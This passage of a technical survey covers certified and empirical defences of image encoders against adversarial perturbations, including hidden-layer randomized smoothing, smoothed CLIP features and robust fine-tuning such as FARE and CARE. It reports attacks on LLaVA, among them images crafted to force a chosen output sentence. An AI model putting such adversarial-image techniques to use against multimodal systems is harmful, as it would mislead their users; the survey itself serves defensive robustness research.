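Nothing in the formula requires x to be an image. We can run the encoder once, add the noise to the feature vector h(x), and count the head's answers. The formula then gives R_F, and dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L gives the input-space radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2L}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The feature-space radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If L = 8, the input-space radius is 0.15. To increase the input-space radius to 1.16, we would have to raise σ to 4, and the head would still have to give the same answer on 99% of the noisy feature vectors.

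So the certificate depends on σ/L. Rescaling the features can't improve it, because L and the σ needed to keep the same votes scale by the same factor.

The same result follows from another way of writing the theorem. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With an encoder of Lipschitz constant L in front, it changes by at most L/σ per unit of input change.

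Moving the noise saves time because the encoder runs once per image, while only the head has to run 100,000 times.

### PixelDP: noise calibrated to the layers before it

Certificates from hidden-layer noise are slightly older than the formula above. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, a method that allows noise at any layer. PixelDP borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of the published result can change when one record changes. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

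A randomized network A satisfies this condition at size r if, for all images x and x′ within a distance r of each other and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(x') \in S) + \delta.$$

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, not a radius and a perturbation. If each class score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise obeys the same inequality. An attack can therefore lower the winner's average score E_k to no less than (E_k − δ)/e^ε and raise a rival's average score E_i to no more than e^ε E_i + δ. The answer can't change if

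$$E_k > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \ne k} E_i + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

To satisfy the privacy condition, PixelDP adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity Δ of the layers before the noise. Sensitivity is another name for their Lipschitz constant. For Gaussian noise and ε up to 1,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\frac{\Delta\, r}{\varepsilon}.$$

Solving for r puts Δ in the denominator, so this is the same division by the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

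PixelDP's privacy argument gives a much smaller radius than Cohen and colleagues' later formula. Lecuyer and colleagues' experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, which makes σ equal to 2.54Δr. With two classes and votes as scores, the winner then needs 90.3% of the votes. At that share, PixelDP certifies a radius of 0.39σ/Δ, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.30σ/Δ.

### Why the guarantee reaches the output

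Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private result is also private. If the noisy feature vector satisfies the inequality above for every set of vectors, then the output does too, however large or complicated the head is, because the output is in S exactly when the noisy vector is in the set of vectors that the head maps into S.

For this to work, the head must receive only the noisy vector. Many networks have skip connections, which copy an earlier layer's output directly to a later layer. If one of these carries clean features past the noise, the head's output could, in the worst case, depend only on the clean copy. All 100,000 votes would then be for the same class, and the formula would give the largest possible radius even though the network was as fragile as before. Skip connections that stay within the encoder or within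 the head are harmless.

Lecuyer and colleagues discuss four places for the noise:

| Position of the noise | How to bound Δ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the image | Δ is 1 | The whole network has to run for every noisy copy |
| After the first layer | The norm of one weight matrix | The layer's norm has to stay fixed during training |
| Deeper in the network | The product of the layers' bounds | The bound gets looser with each layer, and batch normalization is hard to include |
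| Inside a separate autoencoder in front of the network | The norm of the autoencoder's first layer | There is an additional network to train and run |

They recommend adding the noise early, where Δ is easy to bound. They obtained the first certificates on ImageNet by placing a small noisy autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, in front of Inception-v3, an image classifier that others had already trained. The combined network had 68.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 77.5% without the defence, and 59% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.09.

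During training, the network can reduce the effect of fixed noise by making its features larger, which increases Δ and voids the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore rescale or project the early layers' weights after each training step to keep Δ constant. Training still needs the noise, because without it certified accuracy falls to nearly zero.

A PixelDP certificate typically required about 300 noisy runs, which took 0.42 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 42 times as long as a single run.

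Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, add noise to both the image and a hidden layer and combine the two guarantees. Their method also protects the privacy of the training data. Adding noise in two places is not in itself more effective than adding it in one. For example, if a layer only rotates its input, Gaussian noise of size σ₁ added before it and noise of size σ₂ added after it act like a single noise of size √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

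### PixelDP on vision transformers

In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) tried PixelDP on networks that use attention. Since attention has no global Lipschitz constant, they added the noise before the first attention layer, just after the patch embedding. The patch embedding is a linear layer that cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a feature vector. In their CIFAR-10 network, each square is 4 × 4 pixels, and the layer turns its 48 numbers into 192 features.

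PixelDP can use Gaussian noise or Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The original method bounds the layer's spectral norm for Gaussian noise, and its sensitivity in the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, for Laplace noise. With Gaussian noise, the networks trained normally. With Laplace noise, they collapsed even at the lowest noise level, r = 0.03:

| Noise and bound | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
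|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.9% | 72.8% | 97.0% |
| Gaussian, spectral norm | 84.8% | 56.2% | 95.2% |
| Laplace, original L1 bound | 28.9% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Laplace, spectral norm | 85.5% | 59.9% | 96.4% |

The 19.6% on SVHN is what a network gets by always predicting the most common digit. The amount of noise can't explain the collapse, because the Laplace noise had a standard deviation of 1.41r and the Gaussian noise 2.54r.

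Yan and colleagues blame the L1 bound. If one pixel value changes by 1, the total change in the features is the sum of the absolute weights attached to that value, so the exact L1 sensitivity is the largest such sum. The original bound instead adds up the weights for every position in the square, which is right for a convolution that moves one pixel at a time, because each pixel then appears in every position. But patches don't overlap, so each pixel value appears in only one position, and the bound can be up to 16 times too large.

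Training keeps this bound at 1 by shrinking the weights, which shrinks the features but not the noise. Yan and colleagues calculate that this left the signal about 4% as large as the noise, compared with 2.4 times as large under the spectral norm. When they kept the Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 and replaced only the bound with the exact L1 sensitivity, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 70.8%. The spectral norm raised it to 85.5%. So the loose bound explains most of the drop in accuracy, but even an exact L1 constraint reduces it.

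Switching to the spectral norm repairs training but invalidates the certificate, because the standard guarantee for Laplace noise needs an L1 bound. A feature shift with L2 length S can have an L1 length of up to √d·S, where d is the number of features. Here d is 12,288, so using this conversion would require about 111 times as much noise. Yan and colleagues instead adapt an existing result from the privacy literature. Let b be the scale of the Laplace noise and t the ratio S/b. The privacy condition then holds for

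$$\varepsilon = t\,\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)} + \tfrac12 t^2.$$

The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. The logarithm of the ratio between the two noisy distributions is a sum of independent terms, one for each feature, and a feature i that shifts by v_i contributes at most |v_i|/b. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such a sum is likely to be from its average, depends on the sum of the squares v_i², which equals S².

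The repaired networks can therefore get certificates without retraining, but for smaller radii than their nominal radii. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the new guarantee requires a standard deviation of 3.73r instead of 1.41r. A network with the noise level for r = 0.1 satisfies that requirement only up to a radius of about 0.038. Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation of 2.54r, so it remains the better choice against L2 attacks, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

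They also compare the repaired method with ordinary smoothing of the image. On CIFAR-10, both classify about 81% of images correctly, but at an L2 radius of 0.05 ordinary smoothing certifies 75.8% and the repaired method 51.7%. Adding Gaussian noise after the patch embedding, with the same standard deviation as the image noise, certifies 57.7% with PixelDP's inequality. I expect much of the gap between 57.7% and 75.8% comes from that inequality rather than from the position of the noise, because the patch embedding has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so Cohen and colleagues' formula would apply directly to the Gaussian networks.

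In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added the noise just after the first attention layer instead. Accuracy on SVHN stayed close to the noise-free level however much noise they added. This doesn't certify any robustness to input changes, because they had no bound on how far an input change could move that layer's output.

### Latent Space Randomized Smoothing

Zeng and colleagues use the tighter formula at a hidden layer in a method they call Latent Space Randomized Smoothing. They add Gaussian noise halfway through the network, after their distance-limiting encoder. The encoder has an L of 1, so the radius certified at the hidden layer also applies to the input without conversion. The table compares this method with adding noise to the image. "Radius" is the average certified radius, and "time" is the time in seconds needed to certify one image.

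| Data | σ | Radius, image noise | Radius, hidden noise | Accuracy, image noise | Accuracy, hidden noise | Time, image noise | Time, hidden noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 80.8% | 77.6% | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.532 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 99.8 | 47.9 |
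| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.166 | 1.063 | 71.9% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 2.123 | 1.854 | 69.2% | 65.1% | 87.9 | 46.9 |

At σ = 0.25, hidden noise cuts the time by 30% on CIFAR-10 and by 52% on ImageNet, while the average radius falls by 6% and 19%. (The paper gives the last figure as 14%, which doesn't match its own table.)

The ImageNet radii are suspiciously large for both methods. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues' classifier has 44% accuracy and certifies 12% of images at radius 3, which limits its average radius to about 1.4. Zeng and colleagues report 2.1 for the same method at the same nominal noise level. They use a different network, but the gap is wide enough that the two papers may use different pixel scales. The comparison between image noise and hidden noise is still informative if Zeng and colleagues used the same scale for both.

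The depth of the cut strongly affects the results. The next table shows them for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 as Zeng and colleagues convert more of the network's 18 layers into a distance-limiting encoder.

| Layers in the encoder | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average radius | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise on the image) | 93.2% | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 93.2% | 80.2% | 0.478 | 12.7 |
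| 5 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 79.4% | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Cutting after one layer saves no time, while cutting after 13 layers saves the most but lowers accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and the radius by 18%. Most of this loss comes from the encoder, since accuracy falls by nearly 14 points even without noise. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train without batch normalization, and that the orthogonality constraint limits what the encoder can compute.

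They also hoped to save time by adding noise to a shorter vector, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment the feature vector is longer than the image. The extra length doesn't increase the number of noisy copies needed, because the confidence bound on p_A depends only on the votes.

A simpler way to save time is to draw fewer noisy copies. With 70,000 copies instead of 100,000, the largest possible radius falls about 2%, from 3.81σ to 3.72σ. This saves 30% of the time, as hidden noise did on CIFAR-10, where the average radius fell by 6%. With 48,000 copies, the largest possible radius falls by about 5%, compared with the 19% loss on ImageNet. So at σ = 0.25, drawing fewer copies for an ordinary network seems to reduce the radius less than moving the noise does. Moving the noise compares better at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, where the radius fell by only 1.5%.

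### When hidden-layer noise is better than image noise

If the encoder is linear, hidden noise has no advantage against L2 attacks except speed. Let the encoder multiply its input by a matrix W with largest singular value L. To get the same certificate from the same votes as image noise of size σ, we need hidden noise of size Lσ. We can split this noise into two independent parts:

$$\xi = W\epsilon + \zeta,$$

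where ϵ is image noise of size σ and ζ is extra Gaussian noise with covariance σ²(LᵀL·I − WWᵀ), with LᵀL simply L² because L is a number. Adding hidden noise is therefore the same as adding noise to the image, running the encoder, and then adding more noise. Anyone who smooths the image could add ζ as well, but would normally have no reason to.

For the encoder W = diag(10, 0.1) and σ = 0.1, image noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 in the two features. Hidden noise must have a standard deviation of 1 in both, so the second feature receives 100 times as much noise as it would from the image. If W is a square orthogonal matrix, ζ is zero and the two methods are identical.

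With a nonlinear encoder, hidden noise can give a better certificate. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the correct answer is A when |x| < 1 and B otherwise. The encoder computes h(x) = 1 − |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and the head answers A when the feature is positive. At x = 0, hidden noise of any size σ leaves the feature positive with probability Φ(1/σ), so the formula gives a radius of σ × 1/σ = 1, which equals the true radius.

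Image noise can push x out of the interval on either side. With σ = 1, 68% of the noisy copies are classified as A, and the certified radius is 0.47. With σ = 2, only 38% are, so the smoothed classifier gives the wrong answer. Noise with σ = 2 at the hidden layer still leaves 69% of the votes for A, because the encoder computes how far x is from both boundaries before the noise is added.

Such an encoder has to be useful for classification and have a small, proven Lipschitz constant. In REaaS, for example, smoothing the head gave a larger average radius than smoothing the image, but only after training had reduced the encoder's spectral norms. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the best hidden-layer results were only slightly better than those from smoothing the input, for example 0.540 against 0.532 with five encoder layers and σ = 1.

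Hidden noise may also have an advantage over image noise against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. If every column of the first layer's matrix has length 1, an L1 change of size r moves the features by at most r. The same layer can enlarge a pattern spread over n pixels by a factor of up to √n, so the image's features can stand out more clearly from the noise without allowing the attacker a larger feature shift. Image noise lacks this advantage because it is added before the layer can rescale the image or the attack.

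## Stabilizing a pretrained encoder by noise averaging or fine-tuning

So far, each encoder has had one known head, but many current systems use the same encoder with several. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, has an image encoder and a text encoder that give matching images and texts similar feature vectors. To classify an image, we compare its vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and pick the text with the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two language models that accept images, also use CLIP's image encoder. Someone who wants to protect this encoder can't certify an answer, because they don't know which head will follow, so they can only try to keep the feature vector from moving.

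### Averaging the features over noise

In the previous section, random noise gave us the feature-space radius of a head. It can also bound the encoder. We add Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ to the image many times, run the encoder f on each copy, and average the feature vectors:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\xi)].$$

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proves that if f always outputs vectors of length 1, the average of f(x+ξ) over Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. When x moves in a direction v of length 1, the average changes at the rate E[f(x+ξ)(ξ·v)]/σ². Since f has length 1, the length of this vector is at most E|ξ·v|/σ², which equals √(2/π)/σ because ξ·v is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The bound doesn't depend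 on the architecture or the number of features, so it also covers transformers, for which the deterministic bounds are infinite or very loose.

Pautov and colleagues use it for few-shot learning, where a classifier has only a few examples of each class. It averages the examples' feature vectors into a prototype for each class and assigns a new image to the nearest prototype. If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival, the distance from the feature vector to the boundary between them is

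$$\frac{\|c_2 - \hat f(x)\|^2 - \|c_1 - \hat f(x)\|^2}{2\,\|c_2 - c_1\|}.$$

Dividing this by the Lipschitz constant gives an input-space radius. But the paper's theorem and algorithm both square the norm in the denominator, which makes the radius too large whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart. They also use only the second-nearest prototype, though the boundary with another class may be closer. Suppose the feature is at 0 on a line and the prototypes are at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The boundary with the second-nearest prototype is at 0.525, but the boundary with the third is at −0.05. Neither error affects the Lipschitz bound, but a valid certificate needs the unsquared norm and the minimum over all rival prototypes.

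An average is sensitive to outliers and is not meaningful for some outputs, such as sets. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead outputs the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and bounds how far this centre can move when the input moves by up to ε.

Cohen and colleagues' argument shows that a set of outputs with probability p at x has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) at the perturbed input x′. A ball around the centre at x that holds slightly more than Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs there (84% if ε = σ) therefore holds more than half of them at x′. If this ball has radius R, the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs at x′ has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share a point, because together they hold more than 100% of the outputs at x′, so their centres are at most 2R apart by the triangle inequality.

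Finding the smallest ball exactly is too hard for general distances. Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, so even with the exact smallest ball the bound is 4R instead of 2R.

### Feature-Space Smoothing

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, use the same average as Pautov and colleagues but bound its cosine similarity to the clean feature vector f(x). They first measure how well the encoder withstands random noise at x with the Gaussian robustness score:

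$$\hat S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\,[\cos(f(x+\xi),\, f(x))]\Big).$$

The score is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the features and ½ if the noisy features are on average perpendicular to the clean ones. For every x′ within an L2 distance ε of x, they prove that

$$\cos(\hat f(x'),\, f(x)) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) > ε/σ.

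The proof fixes the clean image x and gives every other image t the score ½(1 + cos(f(t), f(x))), which lies between 0 and 1. Let A(x′) be the average of this score over noisy copies of x′, so that A(x) = Ŝ(x). As with the class probabilities in the previous section, Φ⁻¹ of this average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Therefore

$$A(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

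The feature vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is their inner product, and averaging the inner products with f(x) gives the inner product of f(x) with the average vector f̂(x′). This gives A(x′) = ½(1 + f̂(x′)·f(x)), or f̂(x′)·f(x) = 2A(x′) − 1. Dividing by the length of f̂(x′) turns this inner product into a cosine. That length is at most 1 because f̂(x′) is an average of unit vectors, so the division can't make a positive inner product smaller. The condition on ε ensures that the inner product is positive.

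Suppose Ŝ = 0.9, which means that noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.8 with the clean features. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78. Since Φ(0.78) is about 0.78, the cosine is at least 0.57. Pautov and colleagues' Lipschitz constant alone gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. That constant is the new bound's steepest possible slope, reached only when the score is near ½.

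Solving for ε gives the radius within which the cosine stays at or above 0.5:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\right).$$

In the example, R is 0.30. Xia and colleagues estimate Ŝ from 10,000 noisy copies and put the estimate directly into the formula, so their reported radii are estimates of what the theorem guarantees. They do use a lower confidence bound for ordinary randomized smoothing. A simple 99.9% confidence bound on Ŝ would subtract about 0.019 from the score and reduce the radius in the example to 0.25.

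### A certificate for image-text retrieval

With a simple enough head, a bound on the cosine becomes a certificate for the answer. Suppose we want to find the caption that best matches an image. Let z be the clean feature vector and t₁, …, t_K the captions' vectors, all of length 1. The best match is caption y. An attack can make caption k win only by moving the feature vector across the boundary where both captions are equally similar to it, which is the set of vectors perpendicular to t_y − t_k. The vector on this boundary closest to z is the normalized projection of z onto it, and its cosine with z is

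$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(z\cdot t_y - z\cdot t_k)^2}{2\,(1 - t_y\cdot t_k)}}.$$

If the cosine between the attacked feature vector and z exceeds the largest γ_k, caption y still ranks first. Replacing 0.75 in the radius formula with (1 + max γ_k)/2 gives the certified radius for retrieval.

This threshold can be strict. If the similarities to the two captions are 0.35 and 0.25, and the captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, γ_k is 0.987. The noisy features would need an average cosine of more than 0.987 with the clean ones before we could certify any radius.

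On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, many captions are this close together. With σ = 0.25, the CLIP-based system retrieves a correct caption for 56.1% of images without noise and 45.2% with noise, but only 19.6% remain certified at an L2 radius of 0.125, and its average certified radius is 0.100.

Classification is easier to certify than the features themselves. Xia and colleagues trained a one-layer head on 50 ImageNet classes, and with σ = 0.5 the CLIP-based classifier has an average certified radius of 0.82, against 0.83 for ordinary smoothing on the same encoder. They certify only 0.455 for CLIP's features. They attribute the difference to features being able to move a long way without changing the predicted class, but that can't be the whole reason, because with 50 evenly spaced class vectors the cosine has to stay above about 0.7, which is stricter than a cosine threshold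 of 0.5. The trained head computes a new vector from the features, and this vector probably varies less under noise than the features do.

### The denoiser and the mapper

Ordinary encoders have low robustness scores because their training didn't include noisy images. Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute, and existing heads may not work with the new features. Xia and colleagues therefore leave the encoder unchanged and put one small network before it and another after it.

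The denoiser, with about 10 million parameters, removes noise from the image before the encoder receives it. It learns both to reconstruct the image accurately and to keep its features close to those of the clean image. The mapper comes after the encoder and learns to add a correction that brings the features close to the clean ones. Two further penalties preserve each feature's mean and spread and discourage any correction when there is no noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together form a single encoder.

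The table shows results at σ = 0.5 for CLIP and two similar encoders. "Radius" is the average radius within which the cosine provably stays above 0.5. The last four columns give the share of images whose features kept a cosine above 0.5 under APGD, a strong gradient attack with full access to the system.

| Encoder | Radius, encoder alone | Radius, with both networks | Certified at 0.5 | Attack, L2 size 1 | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
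|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 2.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 57.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

The two networks increase the radius by a factor of at least 3.8, though Xia and colleagues trained and tested them on images from the same 50 classes. At size 16, fewer than 1% of images keep a cosine above 0.5 for every encoder. A weaker attack would have hidden most of this decline. Under plain gradient steps, 79.8% of images stay above the threshold for CLIP at size 8.

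The CLIP-based classifier's accuracy, by contrast, stays at about 86% even at size 16. But the attack in that experiment was designed only to push the features away from the clean ones, in any direction. An attacker who wants a wrong answer would push them toward a wrong class.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means for a language model

LLaVA's head is a projection layer and a language model with 7 billion parameters. There is no formula for the feature-space radius of such a head, and nobody has proved that its answer stays the same when the features keep a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original features. The certificate bounds how far the image features turn but does not cover the text LLaVA writes.

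A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which leaves a lot of room. Suppose the clean features have a cosine of 0.9 with some target vector, such as the right caption. If an attack turns them by 60 degrees, another of Xia and colleagues' theorems guarantees only that their cosine with the target is at least

$$0.5 \times 0.9 - \sqrt{(1-0.25)(1-0.81)} \approx 0.07,$$

so the attacked features can be almost perpendicular to the target.

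Attacks on LLaVA can succeed while turning the features by less than 60 degrees. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.53 between clean and attacked features, after the projection layer, for LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Strong attacks reduce that model's scores almost to zero. A higher cosine also doesn't always mean better answers. In one of Xia and colleagues' captioning experiments, TeCoA, an adversarially trained CLIP, kept a cosine of 0.67 under attack, but LLaVA described only 21% of the images correctly. With the smoothed encoder, the cosine was 0.59 and LLaVA described 65% correctly.

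Xia and colleagues had LLaVA classify images from ten ImageNet classes under FOA, an attack that pushes an image's features towards those of a chosen target. Smoothing the encoder raised accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2% at an L-infinity radius of 16/255. At 32/255, accuracy with smoothing was 35.2%. Smoothing used only eight noisy copies and added 0.36 seconds per image in a captioning test.

None of this is certified. Eight copies are far too few for a certificate, and a change of 16/255 to every number in a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of about 24, roughly 90 times the average radius certified for CLIP at the same noise level. The attacks also ran in their original configurations, which were designed for models without random noise. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise to the image helps an ordinary LLaVA considerably, even against an attacker who averages over the noise. But they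 found that the benefit doesn't extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know about it.

### Fine-tuning the encoder to keep its features

Instead of averaging over noise, we can train the encoder itself to resist attacks. TeCoA, by Mao and others, attacks CLIP's classification of labeled ImageNet images and trains the image encoder to classify the attacked images correctly. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this method. The training uses only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the features that other classes depend on. Its loss also depends only on cosines, so training can change the length of each feature vector arbitrarily. This doesn't affect cosine-based classification, but it can affect LLaVA, whose language model receives the features with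 their lengths intact.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It trains a new encoder φ so that every perturbed image keeps the features that the original encoder φ_orig gave to the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\|^2.$$

The ball includes the clean image, so a small loss also keeps that image's features near the original ones, and existing heads keep working without retraining. If the maximum for an image is m, then φ sends every image in the ball to within √m of the same point, so perturbing the image shifts its features by at most 2√m. FARE provides no certificate, however, because its ten-step gradient attack finds only a lower bound on m.

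The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA without changing anything else. They tried to force LLaVA to output a chosen sentence, such as a warning to sell stocks, using six sentences with 25 images each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, either by FARE or by TeCoA, it never succeeded in 150 attempts at 4/255. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. The same attack with 500 steps is much less successful, even against the original encoder.

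### Later robust CLIP encoders

FARE does better than TeCoA on unfamiliar data but worse on ImageNet. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues therefore train one encoder of each kind side by side in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each encoder learns to match the other's output on clean images, which keeps them from drifting apart. The final encoder, CARE, is a running average of their weights. The table compares encoders trained at 4/255. "Attacked" means an L-infinity radius of 4/255, and caption quality is the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions.

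| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CARE | 103.6 | 40.5 | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

CARE improves on TeCoA and FARE in classification but not in captioning attacked images. The figures for TeCoA and FARE are identical to those Schlarmann and colleagues published, so the comparison is fair only if both groups' attacks were equally strong. On a smaller version of CLIP, Nguyen and colleagues found that CARE's robust accuracy averaged 25.5% across ImageNet and the other datasets, slightly below TeCoA's 25.8%.

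Other successors change what guides the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text as a guide again. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finds that images crafted to fool CLIP's plain cosine comparison may no longer fool it when the texts contain richer descriptions, so it crafts the training attacks against such descriptions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs protection too. The gains over FARE have been modest. At a radius of 8/255, the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) raises LLaVA's average caption score by 1.8 points over FARE and its accuracy on questions about images by 1.4 percentage points.

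Malik and colleagues argue that these methods have little room to improve, because keeping the features near CLIP's original ones limits robustness. They drop this requirement and use an encoder of the same size that other researchers trained from scratch on attacked images and captions from the web. Since its features differ from CLIP's, they have to train LLaVA to work with it. The next table shows average results at a radius of 8/255. The strong attack tries several correct answers as targets and repeats the hard cases at higher numerical precision.

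| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, strong attack | Questions, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained on web images and captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 30.2% |

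FARE's caption score under the strong attack is a third of its score under the single attack, so much of its apparent robustness at this radius came from weak testing. The web-trained encoder, which isn't tied to CLIP's features, does far better, but it also learned from much more data, so its lead doesn't establish that the tie limits FARE's robustness. The encoder trained only on ImageNet isn't tied to CLIP's features either, and it does worse than FARE.

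Training LLaVA itself on attacked images helps only if the encoder is already robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the strong attack at zero. With the robust encoder, the training worked best when Malik and colleagues updated only the projection layer and the language model. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

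## Training image classifiers against hidden-layer perturbations

FARE and its successors perturb an image and train the encoder to keep the features unchanged. Another way to train for robustness is to perturb the features themselves and train the whole network to still give the right answer.

### The objective and the algorithm

Cut the network at layer l into an encoder h_l and a head g_l, and let θ stand for all the weights. The objective is

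$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \text{loss}\big(g_l(h_l(x) + \delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any feature perturbation of size up to ρ can cause, and training lowers its average over the images. At l = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. We can't compute the maximum exactly for a nonlinear head, so for each batch of images the algorithm approximates it:

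1. Run the encoder and store the feature vectors z = h_l(x).
2. Set δ to zero, or to a random point in the ball.
3. Run the head on z + δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short way in that direction.
4. If δ is now longer than ρ, multiply it by ρ/‖δ‖, which takes it to the nearest point of the ball. (In the L-infinity norm, clip every entry to between −ρ and ρ instead.)
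5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss at z + δ, and take a gradient step on the weights of both the head and the encoder.

If ρ is fixed, the network can lower this loss by making its features larger, without becoming more robust. A useful method therefore has to set the size of the perturbation relative to something else, such as the length of the features or the size of an input change.

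### Early layerwise versions

Sankaranarayanan and others (2018) perturbed hidden layers to prevent overfitting. They saved time by reusing gradients from the previous batch, and measured success mainly by accuracy on ordinary test images.

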